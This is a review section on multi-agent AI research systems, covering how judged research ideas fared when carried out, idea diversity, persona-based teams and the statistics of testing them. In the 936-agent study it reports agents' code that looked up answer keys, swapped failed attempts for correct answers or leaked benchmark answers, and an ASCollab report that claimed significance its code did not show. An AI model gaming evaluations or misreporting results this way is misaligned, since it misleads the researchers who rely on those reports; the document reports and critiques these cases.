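### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Judges' scores would be a good enough measure of research ideas if they predicted which ideas work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* by having 43 researchers carry out 24 ideas from an AI agent and 19 from human experts. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. The researchers each chose their preferred topics, were randomly assigned an idea on one of them, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Expert reviewers then scored the finished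 projects without knowing which ideas came from the AI agent.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work and lower on every measure after it. When each idea counts once, the differences after the work are not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the human ideas were better. But the AI ideas' scores clearly fell more than the human ideas' scores did. Scores before the work were only weakly correlated with scores after it, and the AI ideas that had seemed more exciting before the work tended to seem less exciting after it.

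Si and colleagues suggest that people who review a plan tend to assume it will work. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative or used too much computation. Some AI ideas also included work that was too expensive to do. One reviewer was impressed by a plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model instead. Researchers dropped human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way, though excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions.

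The way the agent chose its ideas may have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 candidate ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. Choosing the most impressive of thousands of ideas favours those that look better than they are. A research team that generates many ideas and lets a model pick the best has the same problem, whatever its members' temperaments.

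The AI ideas lost almost 2 points overall, more than twice the interdisciplinary team's 0.77-point lead over the lone agent in the Singapore study. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but the mixed team's whole advantage could easily disappear when someone carries out its proposals. It might also survive, since Si and colleagues tested ideas from a single agent, not a team. Their agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, and newer models may be better at proposing ideas that work.

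Testing ideas has also become easier. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that carries out hundreds of ideas in parallel. For experiments on pre-training language models, it could run over 90% of the ideas from two Claude 4.5 models. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) needs no new experiments because it uses hypotheses about two benchmarks with complete tables of results, where each claim can be looked up. It also cites work by Jiang in which ideas that judges had rated as more novel tended to fare worse in hindsight.

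### Whether discussion narrows the range of ideas

It is easier to measure how much ideas differ than how good they are. In a follow-up to the Singapore study, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. It is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between proposals, divided by the number of proposals. In simple cases, the λᵢ are the shares of proposals in each group. Ten proposals split evenly between two unrelated ideas score 2. If eight are about one idea and two about the other, the score is 1.65.

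The next table gives the Vendi score for all 20 topics together, and DeepSeek-V3's ratings of 60 proposals from each kind of team.

| Team | Vendi score | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| Leader and collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| No special roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Interdisciplinary | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

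The interdisciplinary teams wrote the most similar proposals, even though their members had the most varied expertise. Chen and colleagues argue that agents defer to experts and leaders and so settle on safe ideas. The transcripts give this some support, since collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of the sessions with a leader and openly disagreed in fewer than 1%. But the explanation doesn't fit the result that teams with a leader had the second-highest Vendi score (a measure of diversity), well above teams without roles. When the researchers changed only the agents' seniority and let them talk as equals, the senior agents' ideas were slightly more varied than the juniors'.

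A simpler explanation is that the interdisciplinary teams all had the same makeup. In the 2025 study, each consisted of an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, whatever the topic. If the follow-up used the same three roles, its proposals would tend towards biology and medicine. The most common words in their titles include "clinical", "biological" and "bio-inspired", which is consistent with this explanation.

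Writing first drafts independently improved accuracy in the discussions that Kaesberg and colleagues studied. When agents proposed research ideas, it made their early messages more varied but did not reliably do the same for their finished proposals. Among agents described as senior researchers, the average Vendi score for finished proposals within a topic fell from 3.13 to 2.67, and it fell on all 20 topics. Among agents described as students, it hardly changed. These results contradict the paper's own conclusion that writing independently first consistently increases diversity. Perhaps each independent draft begins with the idea the model is most likely to produce, whereas agents who speak in turn have to add something new.

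Using different models looks more promising. When DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 played the three students, the average Vendi score within a topic rose from 2.76 to 3.40. Chen and colleagues did not run the same team on GPT-4o or Claude alone, so the score might have risen because one of those models produces more varied ideas than DeepSeek-V3. Increasing the team from three agents to seven raised the score by only 7%.

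### Variety within a team and across a community

A team with a sceptic, an enthusiast and a methodologist may propose three very different studies. But if a hundred laboratories run the same team on the same model, they could all receive the same three proposals. Kitcher's argument for dividing scientists between approaches is about the whole community, so variety within each team is not enough.

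Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, studied this problem with profiles of 95 real AI researchers. Their system, DivAlign, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to write five ideas for each researcher and score how well each idea fits that person's skills, knowledge and room to grow. It then assigns one idea at a time, choosing the researcher and idea with the highest value of

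fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already assigned.

Suppose an idea has a fit of 0.80 with a researcher but a similarity of 0.75 to an idea that a colleague has received. Its value is 0.65. Another idea for the same researcher has a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.45. Its value is 0.68, so DivAlign prefers it.

| How the system chose each researcher's idea | Average similarity to the closest other idea | Average fit |
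|---|---|---|
| One idea from a short profile | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| One idea from a detailed profile | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Best fit of five ideas from a detailed profile | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| DivAlign | 0.608 | 0.773 |

Detailed profiles improved the fit but did not by themselves reduce near-duplicates, so more elaborate personas may not be enough to produce more varied ideas. Comparing ideas across the community reduced duplication while barely reducing the fit, though a model judged the fit. In a blind test, 16 AI researchers more often preferred DivAlign's sets of ideas to those from short profiles, for both quality and variety.

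A stronger model did not make the ideas less similar. When Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the ideas and gave each researcher the best fit, an idea's similarity to the closest other idea rose from 0.663 to 0.689. With DivAlign's comparison across researchers, it was 0.620.

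## Populations of research agents that run for days or weeks

DivAlign compares ideas before anyone has worked on them. In other systems, many agents carry out research for days or weeks and read one another's results as they go. If they all run on the same model, they may end up pursuing the same idea. Different temperaments might prevent this.

### Sixteen agents with fixed research styles

Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, gave temperaments to all 16 agents in their system, ASCollab. The agents run on GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. They receive data on one type of cancer, including gene activity, protein levels and patients' survival. They are told to find results that are new, well supported and important, but are not given a research question.

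Before the run, GPT-4o writes a profile for each agent that covers six scales:

- Ideas: refining existing ones or generating new ones.
- Collaboration: working alone or with others.
- Scope: exploring broadly or going deeply into one problem.
- Evaluation: critical scrutiny or constructive engagement.
- Literature: relying on earlier work or on intuition.
- Resources: using everything available or working with as little as possible.

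Each agent keeps the same profile throughout the run but updates its area of expertise as it works. The evaluation scale comes closest to describing the difference between a sceptic and an enthusiast. The scales for ideas and scope relate more to how an agent explores an epistemic landscape, a concept Liu and colleagues borrow from Weisberg and Muldoon.

In each of 40 rounds, every agent plans and runs its own study and writes a report. It can search an archive of earlier reports and invite colleagues to help. Two other agents review each report without knowing who wrote it, and a separate agent then compares reports in groups of four. The better half of the reports go into the archive.

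Liu and colleagues compared this population with agents that had the same settings and computing budget but no access to the archive or to the list of colleagues. An expert on kidney cancer scored the 25 top-ranked findings from each group for novelty and quality, and the connected agents' findings scored higher on both. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings were near-duplicates, which the researchers had to filter out to get 25 different ones. The connected agents' top 25 contained no duplicates.

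The control removed communication but kept the styles, so the gain can't be credited to temperament. The duplicates suggest that different styles and expertise did not produce much variety by themselves, although some duplicates may have come from one agent repeating its own work. An agent that can look up what its colleagues have published can avoid repeating it, whatever its style. To learn what the styles add, someone would have to run 16 agents with the same profile and full access to the archive.

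The ratings are also less reliable than they look, because they came from a single expert who had access to all the material from the runs and so could have known which system produced each finding.

Some agents kept their sessions short, some collaborated often and others never did. But copies of one model with identical instructions also vary a lot, as Alizadeh and colleagues found with Claude Code, so some of these differences would probably have appeared without the profiles.

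One of the system's showcase reports suggests that its peer review was lenient. An agent proposed three genes as drug targets in kidney cancer because of their role in ferroptosis, a form of cell death that depends on iron. The agent that compared reports ranked this one first of four and praised its "robust evidence". That evidence included a test showing that seven genes were strongly associated with ferroptosis (p = 3 × 10⁻¹²). But the first agent had chosen those genes because they were already known to be involved in ferroptosis, so the test was almost certain to find an association.

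The report also states that all three genes are significantly correlated with survival, but the survival regression in its code doesn't show this. For each gene, the significant result is not for the gene's activity but for another measure of survival time, which the agent had included by mistake or carelessness. The reviewing agents could read the code but not run it. The idea may still be good, since human researchers later published independent evidence on one of the genes.

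### Five starting ideas that became one

A designer can also try to create variety by giving each agent a different starting idea. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this with teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score from a separate evaluator, and posted the result to a forum and leaderboard that the whole team could read. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

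The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If a model starts at 0.6 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, and training raises it to 0.8, the method has achieved half of the possible improvement. The overall score is the geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero.

In the experiment on starting ideas, the agents had to make the model Phi-4-mini better at refusing harmful requests disguised in various ways. Experienced safety researchers had proposed seven ideas for this. Some teams received none of these ideas, some received one that all five agents shared, and some received five, one for each agent. There were seven runs of each kind.

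Neither kind of help raised the scores. The three averages stayed within one another's margins of error throughout, and the teams without human ideas finished highest.

To see why five ideas did no better than one, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 sort every proposed method into one of eight families. They then measured variety by the Shannon entropy of each stretch of eleven consecutive methods:

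H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the eleven that belong to family i. Entropy is 0 bits when all the methods come from one family, and would be 3 bits if all eight families were equally common.

| How eleven methods might divide among families | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0 bits |
| 10 and 1 | 0.44 bits |
| 5, 3 and 3 | 1.54 bits |
| 4, 3, 2 and 2 | 1.94 bits |

Teams with five ideas began at about 1.9 bits, as in the last row, and teams with one shared idea began at about 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, the value when ten of a team's eleven latest methods belong to the same family.

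The agents could easily abandon their starting ideas. Their instructions told each one to implement its human idea faithfully first, but allowed it to switch if another approach clearly won, and the leaderboard showed which approach was winning. A temperament might last longer than a starting idea because it would also apply to every later choice, if it didn't fade. So the experiment is good evidence against relying on varied starting points, but weaker evidence against varied temperaments.

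A team should eventually settle on one family of methods if that family is the best, so convergence isn't necessarily a failure. Nobody knows whether another family would have done better here with the same amount of work.

### Whether broader searches find better methods

Chen and colleagues also tracked variety in their main runs, which covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. On average, variety stayed near half its maximum, drifting slightly downwards, while the best score kept rising. They conclude that the breadth of a team's search doesn't correlate with its performance.

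These curves are weak evidence for that. The best score so far can never fall, so it will seem unrelated to anything that stays roughly level. In the same data, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, and an appendix to the paper calls this exploratory phase the productive one. That isn't convincing either, because the first improvements are usually the easiest. The experiment with starting ideas is a better test because the researchers controlled how much variety each team began with, although it covered only one problem and the extra variety didn't last.

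Two further runs applied an originality filter to every proposal. An agent could train a model only after another model had rated the agent's method as surprising enough. The filter raised the novelty score of the winning method from 39 to 64 out of 100 in one run and from 42 to 66 in the other. On the benchmarks, the filtered search did better than the ordinary one at reducing flattery and equally well at reducing power seeking. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, the filtered search's winning method was much safer on power seeking but worse on flattery. With one run per problem, these results only suggest that a filter can keep a search original without a large loss in performance. They do show that a filter can maintain originality without giving any agent a special persona.

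### An earlier study with the opposite result

Earlier in 2026, a study with two of the same authors found that different starting directions helped a great deal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Each method was scored by how much of the performance gap between the two models it recovered. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

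Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time. Each agent had its own starting direction, which Anthropic says was deliberately vague. One agent was advised to use interpretability tools (which examine a model's inner workings) and another to think about reweighting the data.

A second team of nine had no assigned directions. It improved more slowly, ended with a lower score and soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own answers. The team with assigned directions kept exploring a wider range.

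The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Wen's agents got a vague hint, while Chen's got a complete proposal and had to begin by implementing it. A hint may leave an agent more room to develop its own method. Chen's teams were also smaller, ran on a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, which could have drawn them all towards the same well-known methods.

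Chance is another possible explanation. Wen and colleagues ran only one team per condition. Their margins of error reflect differences between agents, but agents that read one another's findings aren't independent, so these margins are a poor guide to how a second team would have done. The later study had seven runs per condition and deserves more weight, though only for the problem it tested. Together, the studies suggest that varied starting directions sometimes help, but not reliably.

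Faster progress may not lead to a method that works elsewhere, either. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, in Anthropic's system for training its own models. With Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been noise.

### Teams that form around results

In AutoScientists, the agents decide for themselves how to divide the work. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, usually ran it with nine agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three were analysts, who proposed experiments, and six carried them out. These are different tasks, not different temperaments. A run goes through the following steps:

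1. The agents read the task and the best program so far, then propose directions and criticise one another's proposals on a forum.
2. They form teams, each with its own direction.
3. The teams run experiments in parallel and record every result, including failures, where all the agents can see it.
4. If an improvement is small enough to be noise, an agent repeats the experiment before the team accepts it.
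5. When a team stops making progress, for example after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents return to discussion and may form new teams.

Gao and colleagues compared AutoScientists with Autoresearch, a single agent using the same model and hardware budget. On 24 biomedical tasks, AutoScientists beat an average of 74.4% of human entries and Autoresearch beat 66.1%. Nine drug discovery tasks, on which AutoScientists averaged 64.5% and Autoresearch 46.2%, account for about 6.9 points of the 8.3-point difference. The standard errors of the two overall averages are 6 and 7 points, so the overall gain is uncertain. Because both systems did the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison would be more precise.

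In another test, the systems tried to improve the training of a small language model. AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach a level that took Autoresearch 65. When both started from a program AutoScientists had already improved, AutoScientists found seven more improvements, while Autoresearch found none in 100 experiments.

Gao and colleagues found cases in the logs where discussion changed what the agents did. For example, it steered them away from redundant proposals or led them to drop an exhausted direction. This useful variety comes from agents knowing what others have tried. But the comparison with a single agent can't separate the effect of self-organisation from that of criticism, shared records or having more agents. Nine agents that discuss their plans presumably also use more tokens than one, even if their experiments use the same hardware.

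Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from one of their runs, and the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This fits the results from ASCollab and AutoScientists, but it is only one run. A version without internet access scored 29.4%, higher than the complete system, which gives an idea of how much chance can affect these comparisons.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that uses temperaments at only two points in the research. Before the experiments, an innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a pragmatist considers whether they are feasible, and a contrarian looks for weaknesses. After the experiments, an optimist, a sceptic and a methodologist examine the results. Another agent combines each panel's views. The second panel must also separate supported claims from unsupported ones before the paper is written.

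The three members of the second panel are much like those in the blood pressure example, but their roles also include specific duties. The sceptic checks statistical significance and looks for confounding factors, while the methodologist checks whether the results can be reproduced and whether test data have leaked into training. Three neutral agents given these duties might find the same problems. The roles are also used only briefly, so they have less time to fade than in a project that lasts for weeks.

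### Making agents stay with a question

All these systems except ASCollab can measure progress with a score. Without one, agents may drift towards whatever is easiest to study. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried to prevent this drift in Station, an environment where six agents choose their own research directions and publish papers for one another. Three ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5.

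Du and Chung added two mechanisms. A supervisor agent requires each of the others to submit a research proposal and stick to it for a fixed period unless it meets a serious obstacle. Every 50 turns, each agent also has to stop and reassess its work. The prompts often ask it to take the view of a human researcher in the field and consider whether the work is new and important, and whether the agent is about to give up too early. GPT-5.5 writes all these reassessments, so that agents running on other models get a second opinion.

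To test Station, Du and Chung took the research questions from three recent conference papers, hid the answers, and measured what share of each paper's findings the agents rediscovered. Station recovered 62.7% on average. With the same amount of time for experiments, AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on its model, and OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered 15.4%. Some of the models may have been trained on the papers, but the other systems used the same families of models as Station.

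Du and Chung also ran Station without the two mechanisms on one of the three questions, whether a game-playing program makes plans. Its score fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, or from about 8.3 to 6.4 of the 11 findings. Because they removed both mechanisms together, we can't tell which one mattered.

Even without them, Station did far better on this question than the other systems, which recovered at most 19.2%. Most of its lead must therefore come from something else, such as its mixture of models, the agents' freedom to choose directions, or the way they share papers.

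The supervisor has an effect similar to that of the stubborn scientists in Zollman's models, whose persistence keeps the group from dropping a method too soon. But it applies the same rule to every agent, so none needs a stubborn temperament. The rule also has an end date, which a persona prompt usually lacks.

Du and Chung report that, despite their persistence, the agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers would find uninteresting. The agents also often missed findings that required building a deeper explanation on earlier results. For example, they located the game-playing program's plans but didn't discover that it plans both forwards from the start and backwards from the goal.

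### Nine hundred and thirty-six papers

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, built a server where laboratories of agents could upload reports and retrieve one another's. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led a much larger experiment in 2026, and Maier (2026) describes their preprint in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Their human operators chose topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

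Twenty of the first laboratory's 62 agents posted a total of 32 corrections to their own claims before publishing. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents did not report only successes. Maier says that these habits appeared without anyone imposing them, but agents had less reason to hide negative results because these earned the same credit as positive ones.

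The agents were much worse at interpreting what they found. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant result, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. This is a serious mistake because a small study can easily miss a real effect. If most agents in a population make this mistake, voting won't correct it.

### Reviewers who run the code

One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In a test, its referees received 16 drafts with a known flaw and a corrected version of each. Referees who read only the text objected to the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. The corrected versions acknowledged the limitation, but the referees couldn't distinguish an acknowledged weakness from a hidden one.

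If half of the submissions are broken and half are corrected, an objection from one of these referees raises the probability that a paper is broken only from 50% to 11/21, or about 52%. Making the referees more sceptical could help them catch the other five flaws, but it would probably produce more objections to sound papers too.

Running code worked much better. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The paper's main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees had raised many important problems, but the editor could identify them only by running the scripts.

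During a pause in reviewing, the editor agent read the code behind three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the paper's reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

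### The shortage of new ideas

Ahmad and colleagues had two Gemini models compare 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about 2 points higher for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Their overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

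The ratings are doubtful because the Gemini models read only the text. Elsewhere in the same study, all 21 text-only judges failed a basic check that used papers with scrambled words.

Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers in a single field, continual learning (how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones), and found a much bigger gap in novelty.

| Share of papers that | Agents | Humans |
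|---|---|---|
| introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one | 11% | 76% |

This comparison favours the humans, because their papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which reject work that isn't new enough. The agents' studies hadn't been filtered this way. But this selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. According to Maier, in most of their studies the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and didn't propose a solution.

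The researchers also ran controlled trials in which agents could see one another's scores. The agents converged on an early leader instead of exploring, much as Chen's teams settled on one family of methods while sharing a leaderboard. In ASCollab, by contrast, agents with access to their colleagues' work produced fewer duplicates. This may be because an archive of finished work helps agents avoid repeating it, while a ranking encourages them to copy the leader.

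## How to test a mixed team against clones

To test whether different temperaments help with a particular task, a designer needs questions with known answers and teams that differ in only one respect at a time.

Suppose a designer has collected claims about drugs, each with data from a small trial, and knows whether a larger trial later confirmed each one. The larger trials are recent, so the agents can't remember the results from training. Each team reads the small trial's data and judges whether the claim is true. The designer wants to know whether a sceptic, an enthusiast and a methodologist get more claims right than three clones do.

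### Crossing temperament with discussion

The experiment gives a team's three members no persona, the same persona or contrasting ones. In each case, the members either answer independently or revise their answers once or three times after reading one another's, which makes nine combinations.

Motger and colleagues found that researchers seldom evaluate persona diversity as a separate variable. One precedent is *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, which crossed the same three persona settings with several forms of discussion, but it measured creativity rather than correctness.

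Every combination should have the same budget. With twelve answers per claim, it could work like this:

| Discussion | How to use twelve answers | Final votes | Cost, including reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each member answers four times | 12 | 12 answers |
| One round | Two teams of three answer, then read and revise once | 6 | 18 answers |
| Three rounds | One team of three answers, then reads and revises three times | 3 | 21 answers |

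The last column assumes that prompts and answers are equally long. Matching the number of answers therefore still favours discussion. *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026) has the same problem. It allows 50 model calls per problem, whether one agent works for 50 rounds or five agents work for ten, and acknowledges that the same number of calls can use different numbers of tokens. A simple remedy is to collect 21 independent answers and count the votes twice, once among 12 of them (four from each member) and once among all 21. If discussion beats the smaller vote but not the larger one, extra sampling would have done as well.

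A test should measure the effect of a single round of discussion separately, because later rounds may add nothing. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ten teams of mixed models averaged 84.6% before their members read one another's answers and 87.2% after they had done so once. More rounds brought no further gain.

For the "same persona" setting, the designer should run three teams: all sceptics, all enthusiasts and all methodologists. Otherwise, a mixed team might beat the clones only because the methodologist's prompt is good, in which case three methodologists would do better still.

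Here are some invented results:

| | No discussion | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Same persona (average of three teams) | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| Contrasting personas | 79% | 82% | 82% |

Discussion adds 1 point when the members are alike and 3 points when they differ. That 2-point difference, which statisticians call an interaction, is the evidence that contrast makes discussion more useful, and it is the relevant figure for studying why teams succeed. But the mixed team ends only 1 point ahead of the plain clones, because the personas lowered its accuracy before the discussion began. That final lead is more relevant to someone choosing a team.

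### Controls for other explanations

The nine combinations all use the same model and one wording of each persona. Testing a few more teams can rule out other explanations for a gain or loss.

| Additional team | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same temperaments in several neutral wordings | Scepticism changed the score, when a particular phrase did |
| A gardener, a sailor and a baker, with prompts of the same length | Contrasting temperaments helped, when any three different prompts would have |
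| Three different models without personas | Temperaments are the best source of variety, when different models would have worked better |
| A vote among those three models, without discussion | Discussion between models helped, when pooling their answers was enough |

The wording control matters because a sceptical prompt can easily convey more than scepticism, as happened when Keluskar and colleagues used insulting adjectives. If three wordings of the sceptic score 76%, 79% and 83%, a 3-point gap between one sceptic and one enthusiast is little evidence that temperament made the difference. The designer should publish every prompt in full, since Motger and colleagues found that papers often describe them only partially.

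Team members can also differ in the information they have. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tests teams of forecasting agents that run on the same model or different ones, and in each case gives the agents either the same information or different pieces of it. It then compares each kind of team with a simple pooling of independent forecasts.

### What to record besides the score

Before the main experiment, the designer should check that the personas change the agents' judgements, because a persona that changes nothing can't affect the result. One way is to have each agent judge 50 sound claims and 50 flawed ones alone. A sceptic should accept fewer of both than an enthusiast. If the two agents each accept about 60% of the sound claims and 30% of the flawed ones, the prompts have probably changed only their tone.

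The designer should also record how often members disagree before and after discussion. If they disagree on only 2% of claims beforehand, they have little to discuss. If disagreement falls from 30% to 2% while accuracy stays the same, the discussion has brought the team into agreement without improving its answers.

The test should measure error correlation on the members' first answers, before they influence one another. If the correlation is no lower in the mixed team than among the clones, any advantage the mixed team has probably comes from more accurate members or from the discussion, not from members making different mistakes.

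Changes of answer are more informative when corrections are counted separately from new mistakes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. For a mixed team, the designer needs these counts for each member, along with a record of whose answer the member adopted. If the enthusiast keeps moving to the sceptic's answer and is usually wrong afterwards, the sceptic is persuasive but harmful. When two colleagues gave the same answer, the designer can't tell from the log which of them caused the switch, and would have to rerun the exchange with one colleague's message removed.

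The designer should also count wrongly accepted claims separately from wrongly rejected ones, because a team may only have become more cautious. Finally, the designer should count empty answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, a context-window fault cut one model's score on GPQA from 82% to 24%.

### How many questions are enough

All the teams should judge the same claims. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing scores question by question, because this removes much of the noise caused by some questions being harder than others.

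Suppose the mixed team alone is right on 7.5% of claims, and the clones alone are right on 4.5%. The teams differ on d = 12% of claims, and the true gain is δ = 3 points. The number of claims needed is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ² = 7.85 × (0.12 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,040.

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size, which is called the power. On each claim, the mixed team's score minus the clones' score is 1, 0 or −1, and the variance of that difference is d − δ².

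Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives an equivalent formula based on the two accuracies and the correlation between them. He also warns about the common shortcut of taking the sample size for two independent groups from a standard calculator and multiplying it by one minus the correlation. In his example, the correct sample size is 1,028 questions, but the shortcut gives 515 with several popular tools.

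Many experiments on AI teams use about 100 questions per condition. With 100 claims, the two teams would differ on about 12, and the mixed team would probably win seven or eight of those. It would have to win at least ten for the result to be statistically significant, and the chance of that is about 11%. A win of ten to two would look like a gain of 8 percentage points, so the few experiments that reached significance would greatly exaggerate the benefit. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* partly makes up for its 100 questions per task by averaging over 23 models, but we can learn little about any one model from that average.

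Other comparisons need more claims:

| What the designer wants to test | Claims needed |
|---|---|
| One comparison chosen in advance | 1,040 |
| The same comparison, with ten related claims from each paper | 1,980 |
| Whether discussion helps the mixed team 3 points more than the clones | 2,100 |
| All 36 pairs among the nine combinations | 2,160 |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.1 between results on claims from the same paper. The third assumes that discussion changes whether each team is correct on 12% of claims, independently of the other team. The last divides the 5% risk of a false alarm among the 36 comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can make this kind of correction and calculate power.

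Running each team several times on every claim helps, but adding claims helps more. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions (the size of GPQA-Diamond), going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. The ten answers to a question aren't independent evidence, so they must be averaged into one score.

Nobody can run a thousand week-long research projects, but a test may need far fewer if each project gets a graded score. If the difference between two teams' scores on the same project has a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 32 projects (7.85 × 10²/5²).

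### Fourteen nights of forecasts

*I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026), a newsletter post, describes one person's trial that nearly produced a false result despite careful planning. Every morning, ten agents running on Claude Opus 5 received 30 new posts from Hacker News, Reddit and X, and estimated the probability that each would reach a set level of popularity within 48 hours.

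Five of the agents were clones. Of the others, three each specialised in one site, one considered whether the topic had been popular for the past month, and one judged only the content, without any recent information. Since these agents differed in what they knew as well as in outlook, even a clear win would not have shown that temperament alone made the difference.

Jozefiak used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the post became popular and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the post fails and 0.81 if it succeeds.

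After 14 nights and 4,130 scored forecasts, the diverse team had a Brier score of 0.0225, compared with 0.0275 for the clones, and had won nine of the nights. But Jozefiak had made up a base rate (the share of posts that become popular) that was wrong by a factor of 15. A constant forecast, which gives every post the same probability, tied both teams. Since the teams' scores differed, the tie presumably means the differences were within the noise.

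The arithmetic of the Brier score shows how a team can seem to win without any skill. If a share b of posts become popular and a forecaster always answers c, the average score is

b(1 − b) + (c − b)².

Suppose 2.3% of posts become popular. A forecaster that always answers 2.3% scores 0.0225, and one that always answers 9.4% scores 0.0275. The two teams got these same scores, yet neither forecaster can tell one post from another. A team that relies on a wrong base rate is penalized on every post, so a rival that relies on it less will look more perceptive. A designer can avoid this by estimating the base rate from earlier posts and including a constant forecast in the comparison from the start.

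The trial was also smaller than its 4,130 forecasts suggest. Ten agents judged each post, so there were only about 413 posts, and at a base rate of 2.3% only nine or ten of them would have become popular. Winning nine of 14 nights is also weak evidence, because if the teams were equally good, one or the other would win at least nine nights 42% of the time.

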